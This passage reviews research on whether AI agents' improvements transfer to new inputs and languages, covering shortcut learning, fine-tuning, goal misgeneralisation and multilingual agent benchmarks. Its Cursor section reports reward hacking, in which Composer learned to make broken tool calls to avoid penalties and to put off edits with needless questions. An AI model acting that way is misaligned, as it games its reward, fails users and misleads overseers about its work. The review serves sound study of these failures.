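A shortcut is a rule that works on the source but fails when an incidental pattern in the source changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classifies new pictures that follow this pattern, but it does no better than guessing when the shapes appear in other positions, because it has learned their positions rather than what they look like.

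The training pictures give no reason to prefer shape over position, just as the English messages gave no reason to prefer the order update over the keyword update. Counting white pixels would also work, since the moons are smaller.

Suppose researchers test many such networks on darker pictures with the stars and moons in their usual positions. The networks that best detect position will probably score highest on both the original and the darker pictures, and the scores will form a line even though every network relies on the shortcut. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most of the leading test sets have this flaw. It derives the conditions under which a shift reveals that a model relies on a shortcut, and shows that the line disappears when those conditions hold. So for the shop, Miller and colleagues' line is good evidence about shifts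 that leave the shortcuts intact, but a move to Spanish breaks any shortcut that depends on English words.

Averaging can also produce the line. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched widely used target sets for examples on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. A search designed to find such examples can be expected to find some, but the ones it found are related in meaning, and in some target sets they make up more than half of the data. The shop's average score in Spanish could also hide such a group.

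### Fine-tuning and distorted features

An agent that trains its weights starts from a pretrained model, which may already handle the target well. Fine-tuning trains such a model further on a narrower task. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of adapting pretrained image networks. One adjusts all the weights, while the other adjusts only the last layer, which turns the network's features (its internal description of an image) into an answer.

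| Source and target | Source accuracy, all weights | Source accuracy, last layer | Target accuracy, all weights | Target accuracy, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, then a near-copy of it (CIFAR-10.1) | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| CIFAR-10, then photographs from another collection (STL) | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Satellite images of North America, then of Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
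| ImageNet photographs, then sketches | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| Average of all six sources and ten targets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 59.3 | 66.2 |

Adjusting all the weights gave a score 2.2 points higher on the source and 6.9 points lower on the target. Among the targets, it did better only on the two that closely copy their source, one of which is in the first row of the table.

A tiny network can illustrate the cause that Kumar and colleagues propose. Suppose the network rates how serious a complaint is, and the correct rating is the number of complaint words in the message, x₁ in English plus x₂ in Spanish. Pretraining has given the network the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature equals the correct rating. The last layer multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. All the training messages are in English, so x₂ is always 0 during training.

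If only the last layer is trained, v rises to 1 and the network rates messages correctly in both languages. Full fine-tuning can also change b₁ and b₂, but x₂ is always 0 in the training messages, so b₂ has no effect on the training errors and stays at 1. b₁ and v rise together until their product is 1, which happens at b₁ = 1.27 and v = 0.79 if the training steps are very small. An English message with ten complaint words then gets the correct rating of 10, but a Spanish one gets 1 × 0.79 × 10, or 7.9. The Spanish rating is too low because the last layer adjusted to the English feature, which grew during training, while the Spanish feature stayed the same.

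Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion, and they prove that in simple linear networks it harms target accuracy throughout training, so stopping early should not prevent this harm. In their experiments on real networks, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3 percent accuracy on the targets even when they used target data to choose the best stopping point, compared with 67.1 percent for training only the last layer. Training the last layer first and then all the weights gave the best averages, 85.7 percent on the source and 68.9 percent on the target. With this method, v in the tiny network would already be 1 when full fine-tuning began, leaving no error to correct.

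The evidence for the mechanism itself is weaker. Features should change more for source images than for target images. In one dataset they did, but the difference was small, with an average distance of 0.0188 for source images and 0.0167 for target images. In the tiny network, the Spanish feature doesn't change at all.

These experiments compare two training methods, not one model before and after training. The tiny network improves in Spanish under both methods because it starts with a rating of 0 for every message. A language model keeps its existing last layer when an agent trains its weights, so distortion caused by a fresh last layer should be a smaller problem. Work that Miller and colleagues cite comes closer to a before-and-after comparison. In that work, pretrained models often score higher on the target than the line predicts from their source accuracy, but they lose this advantage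 during fine-tuning even as their accuracy rises.

More recent work has clarified where that advantage comes from. Kumar and colleagues started their ImageNet experiments from CLIP, a network trained on a huge collection of images and captions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2025) separated natural photographs from drawings and other renditions and trained models on the photographs alone. They concluded that CLIP had done well on renditions because its training data contained many images in similar styles. A model that loses accuracy on sketches during fine-tuning is therefore losing something it had learned from examples. The shop's backbone probably learned Spanish from examples too, and could lose some of it in the same way.

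### The coin at the end of the level

Agents can learn shortcuts too. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used RL to train agents on CoinRun, a video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place.

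The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains skilful but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Running to the right and running to the coin had earned the same reward in training, so the agents could not learn the difference from the reward. The coin still had some influence, since the agents missed it less often than they would have if they could not see it.

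The gain from training would have appeared to carry over if measured only by how well the agents survived and moved, but most of it would have disappeared if measured by counting coins. The shop faces the same choice of measure if its improved agent looks up Spanish orders flawlessly but refuses the refunds because refusing was usually right for English orders.

When just 2 percent of the training levels had the coin in a random place, the agents went for the coin far more often, and a larger share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with the coin at various points in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere. For the shop, this suggests that some English complaints without the words "refund" or "money back" might be enough to expose the keyword rule before any Spanish messages arrive.

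*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why very rare examples may not be enough. If the coin is out of place in one level in a thousand, ignoring it there lowers the average reward of about 10 by at most 0.01, and training may never correct so small a loss. The paper proposes minimising the agent's largest regret instead, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. Missing a coin produces a regret of about 10 however rare the level is. The paper proves that ordinary training can settle on the wrong goal if the levels that expose the mistake are rare enough, and that minimising the largest regret avoids this.

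### Special training methods

Many researchers have designed training methods specifically for new inputs. Most use data from several domains, such as several hospitals, to learn what the domains have in common. CORAL, for example, penalises a network if the statistics of its features differ between domains. Group DRO gives more weight to the domain with the largest errors.

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a testbed that compares such methods under equal conditions. The researchers trained 45,900 networks on seven image datasets, each time holding out one domain for testing. Ordinary training, which minimises the average error on all the training data, reached 67.0 percent on the held-out domains. Eight special methods ranged from 65.5 percent to 67.2 percent, with CORAL the highest. No special method beat ordinary training by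 more than one point on average, whichever of three procedures was used to choose settings. Ordinary training also beat the best earlier published results on four of the datasets, probably because the researchers used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned the settings carefully. Techniques that improve source accuracy also improved target accuracy, as on Miller and colleagues' line.

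Koh and colleagues had similar results on WILDS. At the new hospital, three specialized training methods scored between 59.5 and 68.4 percent, all lower than ordinary training did. The exception was a dataset of online comments, where Group DRO raised accuracy for the group with the lowest accuracy from 56.0 to 70.0 percent. That group made up a small part of the training data, so the method could give its examples more weight.

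The finding has mostly held up. Dong and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on data from several sensors and describe the gains from special methods as marginal, though their detailed results are a little more favourable. The best method for each task gained 8.3 points on motor faults and about 5 on recognising actions in kitchen videos with sound, but only 1 on judging sentiment. The method that did best on the videos did worst on motor faults, below ordinary training, so a developer could not have known in advance which one to use.

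*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports gains of 2 to 4 points for a new method on three of DomainBed's datasets. Its experiments kept the image network frozen, which makes the methods easier to compare but lowers their scores. On PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, ordinary training reached 62.2 percent in this paper and 85.7 percent in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments. It is not known whether the new method would still help a fully trained network.

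### Agents that go on changing

A fixed model learns from data someone else has collected, and its mistakes on the target don't affect what it learns, but the shop's agent partly determines its own training data. If it sends Spanish-speaking customers a polite acknowledgement instead of a refund, some will give up, so no supervisor will see their cases and the agent will get no feedback on the mistakes it makes most often. None of these experiments lets a model's mistakes on the target affect its later training data, not even CoinRun, whose agents no longer learn once the coin has moved.

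The experiments also cover only changes to a model's weights, not written notes or edits to the harness. There is no reason to assume that agents improved in those other ways would fall on Miller and colleagues' line. Training usually changes a network in many small steps, whereas an edit such as the keyword rule takes effect all at once.

Self-improvement may also involve hundreds of updates, each building on the last and accepted because it raised the source score. Miller and colleagues followed single networks through training, but always on the same data and with the same objective. An agent may change its prompts in one round and its memory in the next, and small losses in Spanish could add up. The agent could also recover from an early loss once it starts learning from Spanish messages, and a single test on the day of the change would miss that recovery.

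## Observations of current agents: tests across languages and reports from systems in use

Researchers who test current agents across languages usually run only one version of each agent. Their tests show how large the gaps between languages are and what goes wrong but, unlike the English-to-Urdu experiments of Hashmat and colleagues, don't show how self-improvement affected those gaps.

### One set of tasks in 23 languages

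*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) contains 699 tasks from four existing benchmarks, each in 23 languages, for a total of 16,077. They include ordering food, booking travel, planning a trip, filling a shopping cart and answering customers under a company's policy.

A translator can work through an exam one question at a time, but the parts of an agent benchmark must be translated consistently because the customer's request, the product database, the tools, the simulated customer and the grading program all refer to the same things. If the boots are *botas* in the request but *botines* in the catalogue, a competent agent may search for them and find nothing. A translator can also cause errors by changing text that the software needs in English, such as an order status that the refund tool compares with the word "delivered".

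To prevent such faults, Kuang and colleagues had a coding agent run each benchmark and list every piece of text the software reads. The agent marked identifiers and tool names to be left unchanged, shared names and labels to be translated once and reused everywhere, and ordinary prose to be translated freely. Three language models then carried out the same actions in the original and translated versions and reported any differences, and human reviewers decided which were real faults. In a trial on 40 tasks, translating each text separately left mismatched names or references in eight. Reusing shared translations cut that to three, and the full procedure cut it to one but used 3.35 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads and writes).

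Five models then attempted every task three times. The languages fall into groups by resource level, which is roughly how much text exists for training a language model. The high-resource group consists of English, Chinese, Japanese, French, Russian, Arabic and Spanish. The low-resource group includes Belarusian, Burmese, Tamil and Telugu.

| Model | Success, high-resource (%) | Success, medium-resource (%) | Success, low-resource (%) | Drop from high to low (points) |
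|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3 | 48.1 | 44.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 51.2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 9.5 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 45.8 | 42.9 | 40.1 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 45.3 | 43.9 | 36.8 | 8.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen-3.7-Max and GPT-5.6-Terra scored within 0.6 points of one another in high-resource languages, but Qwen-3.7-Max led the other two by more than 3 points in low-resource languages. Someone choosing among them by high-resource scores would have had no reason to prefer Qwen-3.7-Max. In both groups, models solved fewer tasks in all three attempts than in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 34.3 percent of tasks in all three attempts in high-resource languages and 29.6 percent in low-resource ones.

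Kuang and colleagues give no separate success rate for Spanish, only an average for a group that also includes English, so readers can't tell how far apart the two languages are. Some of the drop in the table may come from the quality of the translations, which scored 4.28 out of 5 in the high-resource group, 4.02 in the medium and 3.91 in the low. Human experts rated the high-resource translations and a language model rated the others, so the ratings are not strictly comparable. The ordering and booking tasks were originally in Chinese, so even their English version is a translation.

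*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how much of a gain carries over. It tests four Qwen3.5 models of different sizes on a simulated phone with email, calendar and other apps, in English and ten other languages. From the weakest model to the strongest, success rose from about 17.9 to 31.6 percent in English and from about 9.8 to 18.9 percent on average in the other languages. The gain in the other languages was 0.66 times the gain in English (the transfer ratio), and the gap grew from 8.1 to 12.7 percentage points. Relative to the starting scores, however, the other languages gained more (93 percent, against 77 percent in English). The gain came from replacing one model with another, not from an agent's own experience, so it is only an analogy for the shop's case.

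### What goes wrong in other languages

Kuang and colleagues used a language model to identify the main cause of each of 1,600 failed attempts at the ordering and booking tasks, split equally among English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. A wrong or incomplete result was the most common cause in all four languages. In Thai and Tamil, larger shares of the failures came from misused tools and from control-flow errors, in which an agent repeats a step without making progress or stops too early. Explicit language errors, such as passing a word in the wrong language to a tool, made up only 3 to 5 percent of each model's failures. Most failures therefore looked like ordinary agent mistakes, and a developer reading the logs might not suspect that language was a factor.

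The shopping tasks show one way in which language leads to such mistakes. The search tool ranks products by the words they share with the query, so the agent has to use the catalogue's wording. In low-resource languages, 54 to 69 percent of searches returned nothing, compared with 6 to 17 percent in English. On one task, Qwen-3.8-Max needed 25 tool calls in English and 201 in Telugu, where 126 of its 158 searches returned nothing. Both attempts ended with the same four products in the cart and counted as successes, so the success rate alone would not show the extra work.

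In low-resource languages, agents on the ordering and booking tasks took about as many turns as in English but read 1.69 to 2.06 times as many tokens. The fixed instructions and the customer's opening message alone took 1.89 to 2.51 times as many. In the high-resource languages other than English, the total ranged from 0.78 to 1.23 times the English figure, so Spanish probably adds little. A self-improvement loop that cuts an agent's token limit to what English tasks require could leave too few tokens for Burmese.

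Agents also sometimes stopped using the customer's language. In a sample of 2,000 attempts where this happened, Kuang and colleagues found that 91.2 percent of the switches were to English. Many were short remarks before a tool call, such as "Let me check the weather now". The share of attempts in which the agent kept to the right language was 3.7 to 14.8 percentage points lower in low-resource than in high-resource languages, depending on the model. The success rate doesn't account for language switches, so an agent could refund a Spanish-speaking customer correctly, write half of its replies in English and still receive the full score.

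Caciolai and colleagues sorted failures by the first check that each attempt failed. Claude Opus 4.7's failure rate was 17.0 percentage points higher in other languages than in English. Taking the wrong number of actions accounted for 10.6 of those points, and written replies that the grader rejected accounted for 6.2. Errors in quantities or categories hardly changed. Outside English, the agent also used a larger share of its tool calls to look things up and a smaller share to change anything. The same was true of the two other agents examined this way.

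### Translating more of the environment

When the shop opens in Spain, it can translate only the conversation and leave its policy, tools and order records in English, or it can translate everything. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with customer-service tasks for a retailer, an airline and a phone company. In each task, a language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's policy and use its tools to reach the right outcome. The researchers translated different parts of the tasks into Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino.

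| What the researchers translated | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62 |
| The conversation | 61 |
| The tool descriptions | 55 |
| The conversation, tool descriptions, policy and database | 51 |

Changing only the language of the conversation lowered the success rate by 1 percentage point, and translating everything lowered it by 11. The 55 percent average for translated tool descriptions is only roughly comparable with the other averages because it covers two agents instead of three. With everything translated, success ranged from 45 percent in Thai to 58 percent in Mandarin. The loss could be far larger for a particular agent and kind of task. Qwen3-235B solved 59 percent of the retail tasks in English, its best result among the three companies, but only 25 percent, its worst, after Nguyen and colleagues translated everything.

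Translated tool descriptions led to more errors in tool calls, but these remained much rarer than skipping a required action, breaking the company's policy or misreading the request. Those three errors were the most common in English too. The model that played the customer caused some of the extra failures. It made critical errors in 21 percent of English conversations and in 23 to 31 percent of fully translated ones. Real customers who write in their own language would not have that problem, so the fall from 62 to 51 percent may overstate the decline they would experience.

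Success rates in English predicted success rates in other languages fairly well. Across nine combinations of agent and company, the correlation between the two was between 0.90 and 0.96. This resembles the linear relationship that Miller and colleagues found for image classifiers, though it rests on only nine points. For consistency, meaning how often an agent that can solve a task does so three times in a row, the correlation with English fell to 0.49 in Thai. A shop that needs an agent to handle refunds reliably in another language would therefore learn less from its English records than the correlations for success suggest.

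### Gaps that translation creates or hides

Reviewers of *SEATauBench* approved 2,894 corrections to its translations, but Nguyen and colleagues ran their experiments on the uncorrected version. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) tested how much such faults can matter by making two Japanese versions of the same customer-service tasks. They produced the first with the *SEATauBench* translation procedure. For the second, they also replaced American names, addresses and prices with Japanese ones, had people review the text, and repaired faulty tasks.

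On the retail tasks, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 256 of 342 attempts on the machine-translated version and 279 on the careful one. Qwen3.5-397B succeeded in 236 and 291. A language model judged each failure and attributed 54 of GLM-5.2's failures and 56 of Qwen3.5-397B's to the test on the machine-translated version, compared with 4 and 6 on the careful one. For example, customers gave their names in Japanese characters, but the database stored them in Latin letters, so the agent could not find their accounts. Tool descriptions were in Japanese, but the tools expected English values. Nguyen and colleagues describe software that converts translated values back to English before each call, so the retail counts may not apply to their five languages. On the airline and phone tasks, the two Japanese versions gave similar results.

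Correcting a translation can raise scores by more than the gaps that researchers usually report. Kim, Uhlig and Wuebker (2026), in *GAIA-v2-LILT*, had linguists revise machine translations of 165 research questions in five languages and ran three models on both versions. Success rose by 10.9 to 32.7 points, though not all of this came from removing mistakes, because the linguists also moved some questions to local settings and adjusted their difficulty. In one question, the correct answer was CUB, the Olympic code for Cuba, but the machine translation had turned it into the Arabic word for a lion cub, so the grader would have rejected the correct answer. Even after the revision, every model scored lower than in English, by between 3.1 points (GPT-5.4 in German) and 30.3 points (Claude Opus 4.6 in Arabic).

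A faulty test can also hide a gap. Kim and colleagues found one case in which the machine translation of a question contained its answer. Impossible tasks have a milder effect. Yano and colleagues found that about 10 percent of the original English airline and retail tasks either had no solution or had several reasonable ones, only one of which the grader accepted. Suppose an agent solves 80 percent of the sound tasks in English and 60 percent in Spanish. If one task in ten is impossible in both languages, its scores are 72 and 54 percent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 18.

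The scoring rule can hide many failures. The original benchmark retried attempts that ended in an empty reply or a malformed tool call, and left them out of the average if the problem persisted. Under this rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 93.3 percent on the English airline tasks. When Yano and colleagues counted those attempts as failures, it scored 28.7 percent. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 attempts in each language. It succeeds 75 times in English and 60 times in Spanish, and 20 of the Spanish failures are empty replies. If the shop drops the empty replies, the Spanish score becomes 60 out of 80, or 75 percent, the same as the English score.

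On tasks that needed no repair, and with the corrected scoring, agents still tended to score lower in Japanese than in English. On the phone tasks, gpt-oss-120b fell from 92.7 percent in English to 64.6 in Japanese, but GLM-5.2 solved 98.2 percent in both languages, and GPT-5.6 Sol did better in Japanese (90.9 percent, against 85.1). On the retail tasks, Kimi-K3 fell from 84.2 percent in English to 47.5 in Japanese. Yano and colleagues traced at least some failures of this kind to an instruction to write output as JSON, a data format for programs, which more often led the model to send customers raw JSON instead of a reply when the task was in Japanese. A loop that checked such an instruction only on English messages could well have accepted it.

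The share of the remaining gap attributed to the agents depends on which failures researchers examine. Caciolai and colleagues compared failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 in other languages with its successful English attempts at the same tasks. They estimate that agent failures cause 55 percent of its gap, faulty translation 35 percent and the grader 10 percent. Counting only tasks that the agent always solved in English and never in the other language would have put translation's share at about 55 percent and the agent's at about 33 percent. This is because a bad translation usually makes every attempt fail, while the agent's own mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. Human annotators agreed with the automatic diagnosis in 91 percent of the cases they checked.

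Test makers can avoid translation by having native speakers write new tasks. *Multilingual Evaluation Surface*, from LILT, the translation company where Kim and colleagues work, reports coding tests of this kind with 30 to 34 tasks in each of ten languages, including Spanish. But because each language has its own tasks, a difference in scores between two languages could reflect the difficulty of the tasks instead of the agent's command of the language.

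### Current agents in Spanish

The test closest to the shop's situation is *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026), which ran 4,500 simulated customer-service calls with five voice agents, using the same 150 tasks in six languages. Native speakers reviewed the language and the voices, and callers had local names. Task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Completion was 14.7 points lower than English in Korean and 8.4 points lower in Mandarin.

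Much of the loss in Korean and Mandarin occurred when agents tried to identify the caller. Agents often entered a family name as a given name, because speakers of both languages say the family name first. An exact search for the customer succeeded in 81 to 85 percent of English calls, 60 to 74 percent of Mandarin calls and 26 to 56 percent of Korean calls. More practice on English calls would not necessarily have taught an agent to avoid this error, since callers in those calls said their given name first.

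Spanish-speaking callers still got somewhat worse service. Ray and colleagues combined late replies, interruptions, reactions to background speech, long monologues and misused tools into one score, which was a statistically significant 4.6 points lower in Spanish than in English. The agents spoke for more than 45 seconds at a time more often in Spanish. With 150 tasks per language, the test could also have missed a real difference of a few points in task completion.

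*OmnilingualGAIA2* describes several Spanish tasks that failed for different reasons. Caciolai and colleagues attribute one failure to the translation. The request asked for events whose "titles" begin with a certain word, but the Spanish version used *cargos*, which means job titles, so the agent searched for people's positions and found nothing in all three attempts. They attribute another failure to the agent, Claude Opus 4.7, which did not save a list of apartments even though it had mentioned that step in its reasoning.

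Spanish also kept a cue that some other languages lost. A user asked the agent to delete "my contact from the US" when there were two such contacts. In Spanish, as in English, the singular conflicted with the records, and in two of three attempts the agent asked which contact to delete. In Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian, the translated phrase could refer to one contact or several, and the agent deleted both every time. If the shop's agent learned from English messages to ask only when the wording conflicts with the records, that habit would carry over better to Spanish than to Japanese.

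### An agent trained on its users' work

Cursor, which makes a code editor, continually trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions. According to a daily.dev summary of the company's account, Cursor turns these reactions into rewards for reinforcement learning and releases a new version about every five hours. The source distribution is therefore the agent's own recent traffic. If the shop trained its agent this way, Spanish messages would enter the training data soon after the first ones arrived.

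Cursor compared versions by giving them to different users at the same time. With the new version, users kept the agent's edits 2.28 percent more often, sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages and waited 10.3 percent less. The language tests lack this kind of before-and-after comparison, but Cursor's comparison used the same general traffic that supplied the training data. Cursor reports only overall averages, not results by programming language, the language users write in or type of user, so results could have worsened for a small group while the averages improved.

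The company also describes two ways training made the agent worse. On hard tasks, Composer learned to produce broken tool calls. The training process originally discarded malformed outputs, so the agent could avoid the penalty that a failed attempt might bring by making a broken call (AI Beat, 2026). Composer also learned to put off edits by asking needless questions, according to daily.dev. Both are examples of reward hacking, in which a model earns a better reward without doing the job better. Both can be explained without a change in inputs, because the reward favoured the bad behaviour on the same traffic the agent was learning from.

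The first fault closely resembles the scoring rule that Yano and colleagues corrected. Both leave broken calls out of the calculation, so a loop that used the uncorrected benchmark score as its reward could teach an agent the same trick. The result could also be mistaken for distribution shift. If Spanish messages were harder for the shop's agent than English ones, it would break more calls in Spanish, and the shop might blame the language for a fault in the reward. Comparing Spanish messages with equally hard English ones would help show whether the language or the reward was the cause.

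Cursor says that the reward signal from live traffic is noisy and that progress requires large batches of data. A shop with a few hundred Spanish messages could not supply them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a second Cursor model, which suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether the programmer accepts it. This model handles more than 400 million requests a day. A group that accounts for one in a thousand of those requests makes more than 400,000 a day, enough to measure whether an update helped or harmed that group.

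## Experiments that improve models in one language and test them in others

Hashmat and colleagues tested what happens when an agent learns in English and works in Urdu. Cursor's figures don't measure this kind of transfer, because Cursor trains its agents on the same mixed traffic that they later serve. The three agents in the Urdu experiments had practised only in English and learned nothing during the tests, so any gain in Urdu had to come from that practice.

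### Three agents tested in Urdu

The tasks come from four existing benchmarks: SNIPS, AppWorld, the DROP reading test and SkillsBench. SkillsBench has 87 tasks from about 20 professional fields, and a program grades them.

Gemma-4 31B, an open model from Google, translated the tasks into Urdu. It also wrote the code-switched versions, which use Urdu grammar and mostly Urdu words but keep English names, technical terms and common loanwords. Four bilingual students checked samples, and where errors recurred, the researchers changed the model's instructions and regenerated the texts. The tools and the data inside the apps stayed in English, much as a shop might receive messages in Spanish but keep its order system in English.

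Tool-R0 and AgentEvolver change the backbone's weights, while Autogenesis changes only prompts, tools and memory, and can undo its changes. The table shows how many points each agent gained over its own backbone, with DROP scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Agent and backbone | Benchmark | Gain in English | Gain in translated Urdu | Gain in code-switched Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-R0, Qwen-2.5 3B | DROP | +14.8 | +9.0 | +7.7 |
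| AgentEvolver, Qwen-2.5 7B | DROP | +10.0 | +10.6 | +8.6 |
| AgentEvolver, Qwen-2.5 7B | AppWorld | +33.3 | +20.2 | +23.8 |
| Autogenesis, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | DROP | +1.5 | +1.5 | +2.1 |
| Autogenesis, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | AppWorld | +7.7 | +6.0 | +7.1 |
| Autogenesis, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | SkillsBench | +5.7 | +4.6 | +5.0 |

The largest gains are AgentEvolver's on AppWorld, where the gap between English and translated Urdu grew from 4 completed tasks to 26, out of 168. The small initial gap is weak evidence that the backbone model handled both languages similarly well, since it could hardly complete a task in either.

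AgentEvolver's two gains differ by 13 points. The standard error of that difference is about 5 points, by a rough calculation that treats the four scores as independent samples, so the difference is probably not due to the benchmark's particular choice of tasks. Autogenesis also gained less in translated Urdu on AppWorld, but that difference is only three tasks and could easily be chance.

Less of AgentEvolver's gain carried over to Urdu on harder tasks. On the easiest of AppWorld's three difficulty levels, AgentEvolver gained 72 points in English and 53 on the same tasks translated into Urdu, a transfer ratio of 0.73. On the middle level, it gained 31 points in English and 8 in Urdu, a ratio of 0.27. On the hardest level, it completed no tasks in either language. Hashmat and colleagues suggest that an early misunderstanding can change the state of the apps and spoil every later step, but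 they did not trace individual attempts to check this.

The researchers' significance tests compare languages within a single system, and cover Autogenesis and the three backbones in the table. On AppWorld, for example, the Qwen-2.5 7B backbone earned more partial credit in English than in translated Urdu before any self-improvement (p = 0.001 after correction for multiple comparisons). No test covers whether the gain from self-improvement differed between languages. The researchers do compare the English–Urdu gap before and after improvement in 28 cases, including runs on a second backbone. The gap widened in 22 of them, stayed the same in three and narrowed very slightly in three.

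### The same backbone for all three agents

Each agent started from a different backbone, so the first table can't show whether one way of improving an agent transfers better than another. Hashmat and colleagues therefore rebuilt all three on Gemma-4 31B, again with practice in English only. This backbone was far more capable than the earlier ones, completing 61 percent of the English AppWorld tasks without any improvement.

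| Agent on Gemma-4 31B | Benchmark | Gain in English | Gain in translated Urdu | Gain in code-switched Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-R0 | AppWorld | +12.5 | +6.5 | −5.9 |
| AgentEvolver | AppWorld | +6.0 | +6.5 | +0.6 |
| Autogenesis | AppWorld | +9.5 | +6.5 | +6.6 |
| Tool-R0 | DROP | −10.0 | −11.4 | −16.9 |
| AgentEvolver | DROP | −12.5 | −18.5 | −23.4 |
| Autogenesis | DROP | +1.8 | +1.1 | +1.6 |

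In translated Urdu, each of the three agents completed 95 of the 168 AppWorld tasks, 11 more than the backbone. In English they completed 112, 118 and 123. A developer who chose Tool-R0 for its English score would have done no better in translated Urdu than with the other two agents, and on code-switched tasks Tool-R0 would have been the worst choice.

Code-switched input keeps some of the words the agent practised on, which may make it easier than a full translation. In the shop, the keyword rule would recognise *quiero un refund* but miss *quiero un reembolso*. The backbone and all three agents scored higher on code-switched text than on translated text on DROP, but none of them did on AppWorld. A shop whose Spanish-speaking customers mix in English words would therefore have to test such messages separately.

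On DROP, RL lowered the backbone's F1 score, the measure in the table, in every language, and lowered it more in Urdu than in English. F1 gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the correct one. When only exact matches count, RL did more damage in English than in translated Urdu. AgentEvolver lost 19.5 points in English and 10.1 in translated Urdu, and Tool-R0 lost 16.1 points in English but gained 2.1 in translated Urdu. Hashmat and colleagues rely mainly on F1 because a good translated answer often differs slightly from the reference. Before RL, the backbone scored 61.0 on F1 in translated Urdu but only 32.1 on exact matches. Both measures show a larger loss for code-switched text than for English, so the evidence that RL harmed Urdu more than English is firmer for code-switched text.

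Some of these losses may come from the change in answer format, since both RL methods reward successful tool use, not the short answers that DROP expects. The runs also allowed only 128 tokens per answer, so a model that had learned to explain first could have reached the limit before answering.

### Reinforcement learning in eleven languages

Urdu has a different script from English and much less training text than Spanish, so these results may be too pessimistic for the shop. The most extensive evidence for Spanish comes from language models that solve puzzles, without tools or customers. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) took nine models with 1 to 8 billion weights and trained one copy of each in each of eleven languages, plus one copy on all eleven together. They then tested every copy in every language.

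Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of RL in which a model answers the same problem several times, eight in this experiment. A program marks each answer, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If two of the eight answers are right and each right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so the right answers score 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the scores are equal and the model has nothing to learn from them. Dobler and colleagues therefore used puzzles that a program generates at adjustable difficulty. Once the model solved more than 70 percent of its recent attempts at one type of puzzle, puzzles of that type became harder.

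The researchers trained each copy on 62 types of puzzle, such as arithmetic, mazes and logic, then tested it on new examples of those types and on 30 types it was not trained on. The table gives gains in percentage points, averaged over the nine models.

| Training language | Trained types, English | Trained types, Spanish | Trained types, Swahili | New types, English | New types, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
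| English | 25.9 | 22.7 | 17.3 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Spanish | 24.0 | 27.5 | 18.6 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| German | 23.8 | 23.8 | 19.4 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Swahili | 20.4 | 19.6 | 32.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| All eleven | 23.8 | 24.2 | 20.7 | 8.3 | 8.9 |

Training in English raised scores by 25.9 points in English and 22.7 in Spanish, a transfer ratio of 0.88. The ratio from Spanish to English was 0.87. Training in Spanish raised the Spanish score by 27.5 points, so English training achieved 83 percent of the gain from training in Spanish itself. In Swahili, English training achieved only 54 percent of the gain from Swahili training.

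On new types of puzzle, training in English improved results in Spanish as much as training in Spanish did. But both produced much smaller gains than on the types used in training. The gain from English training fell from 25.9 to 9.1 points when the puzzle types were new, but only to 22.7 when the language changed to Spanish. Part of the difference is due to difficulty, because the new types include 13 that the researchers had set aside as too hard to train on.

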